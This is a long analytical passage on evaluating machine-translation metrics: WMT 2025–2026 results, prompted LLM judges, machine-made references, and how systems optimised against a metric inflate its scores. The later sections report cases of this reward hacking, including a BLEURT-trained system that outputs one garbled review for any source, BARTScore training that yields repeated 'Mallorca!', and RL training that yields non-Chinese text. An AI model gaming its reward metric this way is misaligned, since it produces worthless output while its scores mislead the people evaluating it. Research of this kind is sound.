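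The pre-trained model can't be the main cause. BERTScore and COMET-22 both ran on XLM-RoBERTa, so they shared its weaknesses in languages it represents poorly. On English–German in 2024, COMET-22's segment-level accuracy was 0.047 higher than BERTScore's, but averaged over the 2025 language pairs it was 0.014 lower. This fits the stronger claim about generalisation, that a supervised metric falls behind an unsupervised one on unfamiliar material. The evidence would be stronger if the two years had covered the same languages and used the same rating protocol.

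Training on ratings still helped in another comparison. UvA-MT, an unsupervised entry, scores a translation by its likelihood under a version of Gemma 3 12B, the model from which Google's team built MetricX-25. Without references, UvA-MT scored 0.464 on segments and 0.466 on systems, compared with 0.524 and 0.681 for MetricX-25-QE. UvA-MT's developers had also entered the same model in the translation contest, so the metric was grading some of the model's own output, which can't have improved its scores. The comparison shows that training Gemma on ratings worked better than using its likelihoods alone, but not how a well-prompted Gemma of the same size would have done.

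### What a reference contributes

The five overlap and embedding metrics in the 2025 contest all had professional references, while most of the prompted models had none. This explains much of the prompted models' weakness on segments. TASER's developers submitted versions with and without a reference, both using o3. Adding the reference raised segment accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549, almost level with chrF, but raised SPA only from 0.833 to 0.846. TASER-Ref had the highest average of segment accuracy and SPA in the contest, at 0.698.

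MetricX-25-Ref had the same references as chrF but scored 0.015 lower on segments and 0.062 lower on systems, so access to references doesn't explain why trained metrics fell behind.

chrF, BLEU, BERTScore and YiSi-1 can't produce a score without a reference. They therefore couldn't be used for English–Italian, where the organisers of the translation contest deliberately made no references, or for English–Maasai, where the references arrived too late.

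| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.512 | 0.764 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.419 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.496 | 0.725 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Yes | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | 0.492 | 0.593 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | 0.485 | 0.517 |

MetricX-25-QE matched GEMBA-v2 on segments, but ranked systems no better than a sentinel metric that never received the source. These averages cover only two language pairs, one of which includes Maasai, so they could change a lot if WMT added a third. They still suggest that a developer without references should use a prompted model to choose between systems.

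A poor reference can also distort a metric's scores. The raters scored the human references alongside the machine translations without assuming they were correct, so Lavie's team could tell which references were good. In five pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was clearly better than every system. In three others it was mediocre, ranking between 9th and 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech–German. The table shows how average SPA changed from the five pairs with excellent references to the three with mediocre ones.

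| Metric | Uses a reference? | Change in SPA |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | No | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | No | +0.199 |

The organisers read this as evidence that overlap and embedding metrics depend heavily on good references. That is very likely true, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B never received a reference, so reference quality can't have caused its gain of 0.199. Something else must have differed between the two groups, probably the languages. Russian, Chinese and German are among the languages with the most training text, while the first group includes Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic.

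The same confound affects COMET-22. It may have lost only 0.043 because it can use the source when the reference is poor, or because WMT's old ratings cover Russian, Chinese and German well and its familiarity with those languages offset part of the loss. Vamvas's team avoided this problem with Prism by changing only the references. In that experiment too, training on ratings made the metric less sensitive to reference quality, so the first explanation probably accounts for some of the difference.

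These results also change how to read the 2025 ranking. Overlap metrics led where professionals had translated every text from scratch, but most people who evaluate translation don't have such references for their own texts.

### Errors that the averages hide

Some 2025 systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic metrics used to select entrants did not detect a serious problem.

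Lavie's team tested whether metrics could identify "catastrophic" translations, which they defined as those a rater scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1, the balance of precision and recall. Choosing the cut-off on the test data favours the metrics. The first row shows how well a second human rater's scores identified the same translations.

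| Judge | Fitted to ratings? | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | – | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | No | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 79% | 47% | 51% |
| BERTScore | No | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 76% | 25% | 29% |
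| chrF | No | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Sentinel, source only | Yes | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look better than they are. If a share *p* of the translations is catastrophic, a program that flags every translation has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The source-only sentinel and many other metrics scored 76%, which is what flagging every translation would score if about 61% of the Arabic ones were catastrophic. GPT-4.1's 84% is therefore only a modest improvement on using no metric.

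Neither kind of metric did consistently well. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were the best on Serbian, but GEMBA-v2, which also prompts a GPT model, was worse than COMET-22. chrF's 17% is surprising, because Serbian in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score near zero. Perhaps raters gave some Latin-script translations more than 10 points, in which case chrF would have flagged too many.

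Challenge sets from the same contest showed further errors of this kind. One set, CoDrift, contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The supervised metrics COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on empty outputs and on text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages, and some metrics gave these outputs unexpected scores too.

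A third set, GAMBIT+, has pairs of translations that differ only in whether a person with a given job is male or female, where the source leaves this open. A fair metric would score both the same. The average gap between the two scores, on a normalised scale, was over 100% for UvA-MT, about 70% for rankedCOMET and under 4% for Polycand. UvA-MT is unsupervised and the other two are versions of COMET, which learns from ratings, so training on ratings doesn't predict how biased a metric is.

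### Machine-made references in 2026

For 2026, WMT asked participants with limited computing power to focus on eight of the 21 language pairs. Four of these were also in the 2025 contest: Czech–German, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. The other four were new: Czech–Vietnamese, Chinese–Japanese, and English into Indonesian and Northern Sámi. Raters used contrastive ESA, with three translations on the screen.

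Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built many of that year's references automatically. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. A program then chose one candidate for each document using scores from three supervised reference-free metrics, MetricX-24, COMETKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL.

Their first version of this program chose text in the wrong language for 154 documents, according to a language identifier, though nine of these were Indonesian texts that the identifier had mislabelled as Malay. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The trained metrics had scored fluent text in a language with plenty of data higher than a correct translation in a language with little.

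Asking GPT-5.5 to correct the chosen translations did not reliably fix this. With two of the prompts they tried, 21 and 24 of the 154 documents stayed in the wrong language. Kanojia's team instead subtracted a penalty from each candidate's score:

$$F(c) = z(c) - 3\,p(c)$$

Here *z*(*c*) is the candidate's MetricX score, standardised against the document's other candidates so that higher is better. If the identifier classifies the text as being in the wrong language, *p*(*c*) is its confidence, and otherwise *p*(*c*) is 0. Suppose a Russian candidate has a standardised score of 1.5 and a Kazakh one has 1.3. If the identifier is 98% confident about the Russian text, its score falls to −1.44 and the Kazakh translation is chosen. The program chose 162 wrong-language documents without the penalty and none with it. This supports Zouhar and colleagues' earlier advice to combine COMET with a simple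 language check.

Kanojia's team had tested all three metrics on 25,824 rated translations from 2025, in seven language pairs, to decide which one should guide the choice. When two translations of the same text differed in quality, each metric identified the better one only 56% to 58% of the time. For ranking whole systems, MetricX had the highest Kendall's tau (0.29), followed by COMETKiwi (0.17) and xCOMET (0.12). xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human rater marked 0.72. The number of errors xCOMET marked correlated only weakly with the human score (−0.14), compared with −0.69 for the number of errors people marked.

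They also report that MetricX had a correlation of 0.495 with human scores when only the best translation of each paragraph was considered, far above the other two metrics. That figure probably overstates MetricX's accuracy because it combines language pairs. The best Estonian and Icelandic translations had lower human scores and worse MetricX scores than those in the other languages, which would produce a correlation even if MetricX could not tell better translations from worse ones within any one language.

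Raters scored the resulting references along with the competing systems, and the references varied widely in quality. Where the program had kept a translation by one of the leading general-purpose models, the references came within two ESA points of the strongest systems. They were 14 to 17 points behind where it had kept one by a smaller open model specialised in translation, and 24 points behind on speech transcripts.

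The automatic references still seem good enough for ranking systems with chrF. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, chrF's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking using automatic references and 0.82 using human ones. Across all 16 language pairs, tau with the automatic references was 0.63. Kanojia and colleagues tested only chrF this way, and could compare the two kinds of reference only in language pairs with human translations, so the result may not hold for BERTScore or for Kazakh.

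References made this way also favour the systems that produced them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references and got the highest chrF of any system, 64.0, but human raters placed it eighth. MetricX, which was trained on human ratings, chose most of these references, so chrF scores computed against them are not entirely independent of human ratings, even though chrF's formula is unsupervised.

### The 2026 results

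The organisers presented their findings in October 2026 under the title *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the programme on Machine Translate. The figures below come from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on the team's own translation models that reprints the organisers' results for the eight priority pairs. The segment-level statistic is now pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), apparently calculated over translations that a rater saw on the same screen. The system-level statistic is still SPA.

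| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Uses a reference? | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | No | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | No | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
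| BERTScore | No | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The prompted models were far ahead on segments, where they had trailed the older metrics in 2025. Their lead was much smaller on systems, with Gemini 0.034 ahead of chrF. spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, was almost as good as chrF at ranking systems.

Newer models probably explain part of the change, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash are more capable than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The new statistic, PDP, also suits prompted models better because, unlike tie-calibrated accuracy, it doesn't count a tie as a complete failure when the human scores differ slightly. Contrastive rating may also have contributed. Zouhar and colleagues found that it reduces noise in the human scores, and less noise lets a good metric reach a higher correlation.

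COMET-22 and BERTScore again shared a pre-trained model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, but this time COMET-22 was ahead by 0.114 on segments and 0.004 on systems. The change of statistic is unlikely to be the only reason for this reversal, since COMET-22 had beaten BERTScore on English–German in 2024 under both statistics. The references are a more plausible reason, because BERTScore compares a translation only with its reference, while COMET-22 also compares it with the source, which helps when the reference is itself a flawed machine translation.

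These results count against the stronger claim about generalisation. COMET-22 did better than BERTScore even though it was trained on ratings collected years before these translation systems existed and half of the priority language pairs were new to the contest. But chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22 did, and chrF's average was well above xCOMET-XXL's. On this evidence, supervised metrics vary too much on new material for anyone to predict from supervision alone whether one will beat an unsupervised metric.

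### Whether prompted models escape the trade-off

Gemini 3.6 Flash appears to have agreed closely with human judgments and generalised to new material. It was not fitted to WMT's ratings for the shared task, and it beat COMET-22 by an average of 0.094 across language pairs, four of them new. It also needed no reference, so the poor quality of some references could not affect it.

Prompting needs a strong model to work well. In the 2025 contest, Mistral 7B scored 0.274 on segments and 0.527 on systems, and its system score was not much better than that of the source-only sentinel. In 2026, the entry gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.697, below chrF and COMET-22. Small models have improved since, as the title of the 2026 findings indicates. Guttmann and colleagues report that prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human rankings of systems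 better than fine-tuned metrics do.

Prompt wording matters less with a strong model. Tencent's team built a more elaborate judge, TransRubric, which checks a translation against a list of criteria and records each error before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as its model, TransRubric averaged 0.832 on the 2026 data, compared with 0.830 for the organisers' prompt.

They also compared TransRubric, with two other models as judges, against ten annotators who had majored in English. On 651 pairs of translations between Chinese and English, TransRubric chose the better translation 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of them did better than TransRubric. Experts produced the correct answers by revising the annotators' own scores, so the test should, if anything, have favoured the annotators.

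*Hy-MT3* also describes TransRubric as much more consistent than the ten people, because the standard deviation of its scores for a translation was 3.3 points over ten runs, while that of the people's scores was 15.6. This compares repeated runs of the same models with scores from different people. A fairer test would have one person score the same translation ten times.

It remains uncertain how well models judge translations into languages with very little data. Garland and Berger wanted to know whether the newest models do this better than slightly older ones, but they had no rated translations into Northern Sámi and did not speak it. So they took 2,000 existing segments, damaged half of them by adding and deleting random words, inserting source text and changing punctuation, and tested whether models could tell the two halves apart. General-purpose commercial models seemed to do better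 than NorMistral-11B, an open model trained for Norwegian and related languages, though the prompt had been written for the commercial models.

Random damage is also easier to notice than a plausible mistranslation, so the question remains open after this test. Garland and Berger submitted two versions to the contest. One used GPT-5.4 throughout, and the other switched to the newer GPT-5.6 Terra for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. An average over eight language pairs, such as Gemini's 0.830, can hide a poor result on Northern Sámi.

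The prompted models may also have learned from WMT's public ratings during training. If so, they are in effect supervised, and their success does not show whether a metric can work without human judgments. Using open models such as Gemma and Qwen doesn't settle the question, because their developers release the weights but not the full training data.

Gemini 3.6 Flash can't have memorised the human ratings used to test it in the 2026 contest, because WMT (2026) had listed it as a planned baseline by late July and expected the ratings to be complete only around September. The model could still have learned from older ratings how WMT's raters tend to score, and the 2025 ratings covered four of the eight priority language pairs.

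If Gemini's lead over chrF on the priority list is as large for Czech–Vietnamese, Chinese–Japanese, Indonesian and Northern Sámi as for the four pairs with 2025 ratings, then earlier ratings of the same language pair can't be the main reason for it. The model could still have learned a general way of scoring translations from ratings in other languages, as COMET does. Measuring how much prompted judges depend on human ratings of translations would require training a model with fully documented data twice, once with the ratings and once without them.

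## Systems optimised against the metric that scores them

In the 2025 contest, chrF ranked whole systems better than COMET and MetricX did, partly because developers had tuned some of the translation systems on trained metrics. Developers tend to tune on metrics that agree well with human judgments. The tuned systems produce whatever the metric scores highly, so the metric then scores outputs unlike those it was trained on, even if the languages and source texts stay the same.

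Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term "metric interference" for optimising a system against the metric that scores it. The interference is direct when the metric picks the final translation from several candidates, and indirect when it influences the system's weights, either by selecting training data or by serving as the reward during training.

A simple model shows why optimising against a metric inflates its scores. Suppose the metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance among the candidates for one sentence. A candidate that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better, and the other 5 are error. If a second metric shares half of that error, it will score the same candidate 7.5 points above average, on average,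 and so will also overstate the improvement.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation systems usually look for a translation that the model considers highly probable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps several promising partial translations as it goes. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples a set *C* of candidates and picks the one that is most similar to the others according to a metric *u*:

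$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C} u(h,h')$$

The other candidates stand in for the reference, which the system doesn't have. Suppose the source says that Green left the band in 1970, and the system samples three translations:

- A: "Green left the group in 1970."
- B: "Green quit the band in 1970."
- C: "Green left the band in 1980."

An imaginary metric compares two candidates by starting at 1 and subtracting 0.05 if one has "group" where the other has "band", 0.10 if one has "quit" where the other has "left", and 0.30 if the years differ. The table leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself. Including these comparisons would not change the order.

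| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.85 | – | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | 0.625 |

A scores highest, and C scores lowest because its year differs from the other two. If the metric subtracts only 0.01 for a different year, the averages become 0.895 for A, 0.870 for B and 0.915 for C. C now scores highest because its wording lies between that of A and B, so the system outputs the wrong year even though two of the three candidates have the right one.

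MBR decoding takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons. Reranking takes less because it scores each candidate once with a reference-free metric and keeps the best, but it lacks the protection of comparing candidates with each other. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) reranked 1,000 English–German candidates with two versions of COMET-QE, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Professional translators rated the results 4.05 and 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.47 for beam search.

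### Numbers and names

The example with the wrong year is adapted from a real one in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to search for errors that COMET overlooks. They sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German, and compared the translations selected using different metrics. They tested early versions of COMET, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

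With BLEU as the metric, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for a COMET model trained on DA ratings and 16.6% for one trained on MQM ratings. More of the translations selected with COMET also had misspelled or incorrect names.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by changing one item at a time in a correct translation and recording how far COMET's score fell. Changes to numbers lowered it by 0.037 on average and changes to names by 0.068, but similar changes to ordinary nouns lowered it by 0.232. The pattern persisted when they compared beam-search translations with human references, so the poor quality of sampled candidates was not the only cause.

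In 2021, WMT's organisers tested COMET on otherwise correct translations with swapped numbers and found that it usually scored the correct version higher. But in MBR decoding, candidates differ in many ways at once, and a slightly better choice of words easily outweighs a small penalty for a wrong number.

Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers or names to its training data and lowered their ratings. On English–German, the F1 for matching numbers rose from 89.1% to 90.2%, still below chrF++'s 93.4%. They suspect that the pre-trained model represents different numbers too similarly for fine-tuning to separate them.

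### Bias that spreads to related metrics

Developers who optimise on one metric often report results on another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this is enough to avoid metric bias. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs and used a range of metrics to choose among them. The table gives some of the average scores.

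| Output chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 57.0 | 27.1 |

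On each metric, the best-scoring output was the one selected using that metric. Translations selected using MetricX also scored well above greedy decoding on xCOMET, and vice versa, which looks like independent confirmation that the translations had improved.

Human raters disagreed with the metrics. Kovacs's team had them mark errors under MQM in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Decoding with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and in some cases it was significantly worse. On Chinese–English user reviews, the average error score rose from 2.28 with greedy decoding to 2.93 with MetricX. Fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22, but accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, xCOMET-XXL gave a perfect score to a translation that said a seller did not have an item in stock, when the source said the seller had not yet shipped it.

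Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest those gains came mostly from better fluency and style, which newer language models already have. They found no clear effect of domain. Only one person rated each translation, so individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern.

Their remedy is to rank the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and output the one with the best average rank. The best combination included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU, and raters scored its output significantly better than that of greedy decoding. An error that one metric misses may still lower the scores from others. In the shipping example, COMET-22 scored the false translation below the greedy one.

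Pombal and colleagues compared the two kinds of interference. For the indirect kind, they trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen either at random or by CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. Each of these three metrics scored the model trained on its own selection highest, but most other metrics, including BLEU, also scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random pairs.

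On English–Chinese, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. This disagreement came from about a third of the segments, while the two metrics still moved in the same direction on about 63%. Decoding with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores for individual translations, but to a lesser extent.

MintAdjust is a proposed method for correcting the evaluation instead of the decoding. It learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations by systems that did not optimise on COMET. It then replaces COMET's actual score for the optimised system with the predicted one. It needs no human ratings.

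The test case was Tower-v2, a system from the 2024 contest that used COMET for MBR decoding. It ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. In comparisons of Tower-v2 with other systems, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.8277 for COMET and 0.8278 for MintAdjust. Against only the strongest rivals, SPA was 0.678 for COMET and 0.685 for MintAdjust. A version of MintAdjust with different inputs reached 0.866 on all comparisons, but it was the best of 18 that the team tried on the same data, so its advantage may be partly luck.

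### The 2025 contest without tuned systems

To measure how much such tuning had affected their 2025 results, Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level SPA using only systems that developers were very unlikely to have tuned on metrics. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | SPA, all systems | SPA, selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
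| YiSi-1 | No | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | No | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Yes | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Yes | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| GEMBA-v2, prompted | No | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| Command R7B, prompted | No | 0.568 | 0.478 |
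| UvA-MT | No | 0.466 | 0.374 |

Leaving out the other systems shrank COMET-22's gap to chrF from 0.080 to 0.016, a reduction of 80%. The reduction was 64% for MetricX-25-QE, 40% for MetricX-25-Ref and only 11% for COMETKiwi-22.

COMET-22 also went from trailing BERTScore by 0.061 to leading it by 0.006. The two use the same pre-trained model, so BERTScore's lead in 2025 had seemed to support the stronger claim about generalisation. At the system level, that lead depended on the tuned systems. The organisers did not repeat the analysis for single segments, where COMET-22 had also trailed BERTScore.

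The 80% may overstate the effect of tuning, because removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank. Command R7B and UvA-MT each lost about 0.09, although developers are unlikely to have tuned on either. The translation-only sentinel gained the most, 0.112, and nobody would deliberately optimise a system on a metric that can't check meaning. The sentinel may favour the same kinds of translation as COMET, since it was trained on similar ratings with the same base model. Fluency alone may also have been a better guide to quality among the remaining systems. Removing the same number of untuned systems at random would help separate these explanations.

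*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in its automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic. MetricX-24 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a better score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (−5.7 against −7.6, where higher is better), but GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, gave it a worse one (75.0 against 84.5). Tuning against a metric can produce this kind of disagreement, but the ranking does not identify which systems had been tuned, so the disagreement may have other causes.

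### Whether unsupervised metrics are safer

YiSi-1 and chrF hardly changed in the 2025 analysis, but this may only mean that few developers optimise on them today, although many used to. Reinforcement learning trains a system to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and *RIVAL* (2025) reports that early work applying it to translation used BLEU as the reward. Later work used learned metrics such as xCOMET.

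Freitag and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they optimised for both kinds of metric and had professionals rate the output. The table shows their results for English–German translation, using MBR decoding over 1,000 candidates.

| Output | BLEU | chrF | YiSi-1 | BLEURT | MQM errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
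| Beam search | 34.3 | 62.5 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 57.7 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

Decoding with chrF or YiSi-1 raised that metric's own score, but raters found slightly more errors than in the beam-search output. Only BLEURT, the supervised metric, brought a statistically significant improvement. On German–English, the error score was 0.345 for beam search, 0.380 with chrF, 0.307 with YiSi-1 and 0.272 with BLEURT. Unsupervised metrics, like supervised ones, can therefore reward changes that people don't value.

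BLEURT correctly scored the human translation above beam search, but it still inflated the scores of its own choices, placing them above the human translation even though raters found more than four times as many errors in them. BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 ranked the BLEURT output last, although it was the best of the machine translations. Overlap metrics can thus be biased against systems tuned on a neural metric, because the wording of these systems tends to be less predictable. This may partly explain why chrF had an SPA of only 0.596 on Pombal's comparisons with Tower-v2, while COMET had 0.828.

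Training a system on a metric tests the metric more severely than using it to choose among samples, because training can teach the system to produce outputs it would otherwise almost never generate. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on three supervised and three unsupervised metrics. They used minimum risk training, generating 12 candidates for each source text and adjusting the system to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

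Two metrics led to collapse, the supervised BLEURT and the unsupervised BARTScore. The English–German system trained on BLEURT learned to produce a garbled hotel review regardless of the source text. Two nearly identical versions of the review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave one of them 0.87 when the reference was "123". The German–English system trained on BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, so a likelihood metric can score it highly.

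Training on BERTScore or BLEU caused no such collapse but changed little. BERTScore rose by 0.7% on English–German and BLEU did not rise, probably because Yan's team had already used BLEU to select the starting model. Training on COMET raised COMET by 13.4% without a collapse, but BLEU fell by 14.8%. The team did not have people rate the translations, so they could not tell whether the COMET-trained system was better or worse. COMET also learned from ratings, so the way a metric computes its score evidently matters too. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse.

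Newer training methods have the same problem. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that a model trained to translate English into Chinese, using a standard reinforcement-learning method with two rewards, produced text that was not Chinese about 70% of the time. A version of the method designed to balance the rewards cut this to 5.6%. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX scores highly and that such training can exploit.

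*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on COMET or CometKiwi alone raised their scores while BLEU fell rapidly, as the model turned to vague paraphrases and copied source words. When BLEU was added to the reward, BLEU and COMET rose together. This is weak evidence of better translation, because both metrics were now part of the reward, which also made BLEU a target for optimisation again.

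Developers are also starting to optimise systems against prompted language models. The organisers of the 2025 translation contest noted that some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA, one of the judges in the preliminary ranking, as a reward. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model specialised in evaluation, for MBR decoding on Chinese–English, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. GPT-4.1's stable results in the 2025 analysis may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would rank systems trained to maximise its scores.

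## Summarisation, dialogue and other tasks

Outside translation, human ratings are scarcer, and raters often score several qualities separately, such as fluency, relevance and completeness. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data into sentences. None of the metrics was trained on ratings, and none correlated even moderately with human judgments on single outputs.

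### Data-to-text generation

Novikova and colleagues tested metrics on 2,460 outputs from three systems that write replies about hotels and restaurants for spoken enquiry services. For example, the input might specify a moderately priced restaurant in a certain area, and a person would write "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X." Three crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. Some metrics measured word overlap with human-written references, as BLEU does. Others needed no reference and measured properties such as sentence length, readability or how easily a grammar parser could analyse the sentence.

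The table shows the best word-based metric for informativeness in each combination of system and dataset, with its Spearman correlation. A metric that assigned random numbers had correlations of up to 0.09.

| Dataset | System | Best word-based metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (restaurants) | TGen | BLEU with single words | 0.30 |
| BAGEL (restaurants) | LOLS | ROUGE | 0.20 |
| SFHotel | RNNLG | BLEU with single words | 0.09 |
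| SFHotel | LOLS | LEPOR | 0.14 |
| SFRest (restaurants) | RNNLG | A measure of similar meaning | 0.13 |
| SFRest (restaurants) | LOLS | LEPOR | 0.28 |

Both the size of the correlation and the best metric change from row to row, even though none of these metrics was trained on human ratings and so could not overfit them. One reason is that these metrics mainly detect bad outputs. Among outputs that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, which made up at most 7% of the total, word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Among the rest, the correlations barely reached 0.2. For example, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". People gave this output the top score of 6, while the overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

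The results also depended on which quality people were rating. For TGen's outputs on BAGEL, the number of words per sentence correlated with informativeness at 0.33, the highest correlation in the study, while the number of characters correlated with naturalness at −0.25. Longer sentences contained more of the required facts but sounded less natural. A metric fitted to the informativeness ratings would probably reward length, and would then be a poor measure of the same sentences' naturalness.

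Novikova's team also trained a model to combine word-based and grammar-based metrics. Its scores agreed closely with human judgments within one domain, but not well enough across domains. This supports the view that supervised metrics generalise poorly. However, the team mentions the experiment only briefly and gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the combined metric did worse than the separate metrics across domains or just stopped doing better than them.

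### Reusing translation ratings

Sellam and colleagues, who developed BLEURT, tested it in more detail on data-to-text generation. They used 4,677 pairs of outputs and references from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, in which nine systems described things such as buildings and cities from one to five facts. People had rated the outputs separately for meaning, grammar and fluency. The team trained BLEURT on anywhere from none to about half of these ratings and tested it on the rest.

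| Earlier training of BLEURT | WebNLG ratings needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only BERT's general pre-training | About a third of the data | Better than BLEU, TER, METEOR and BERTScore on most of the tests |
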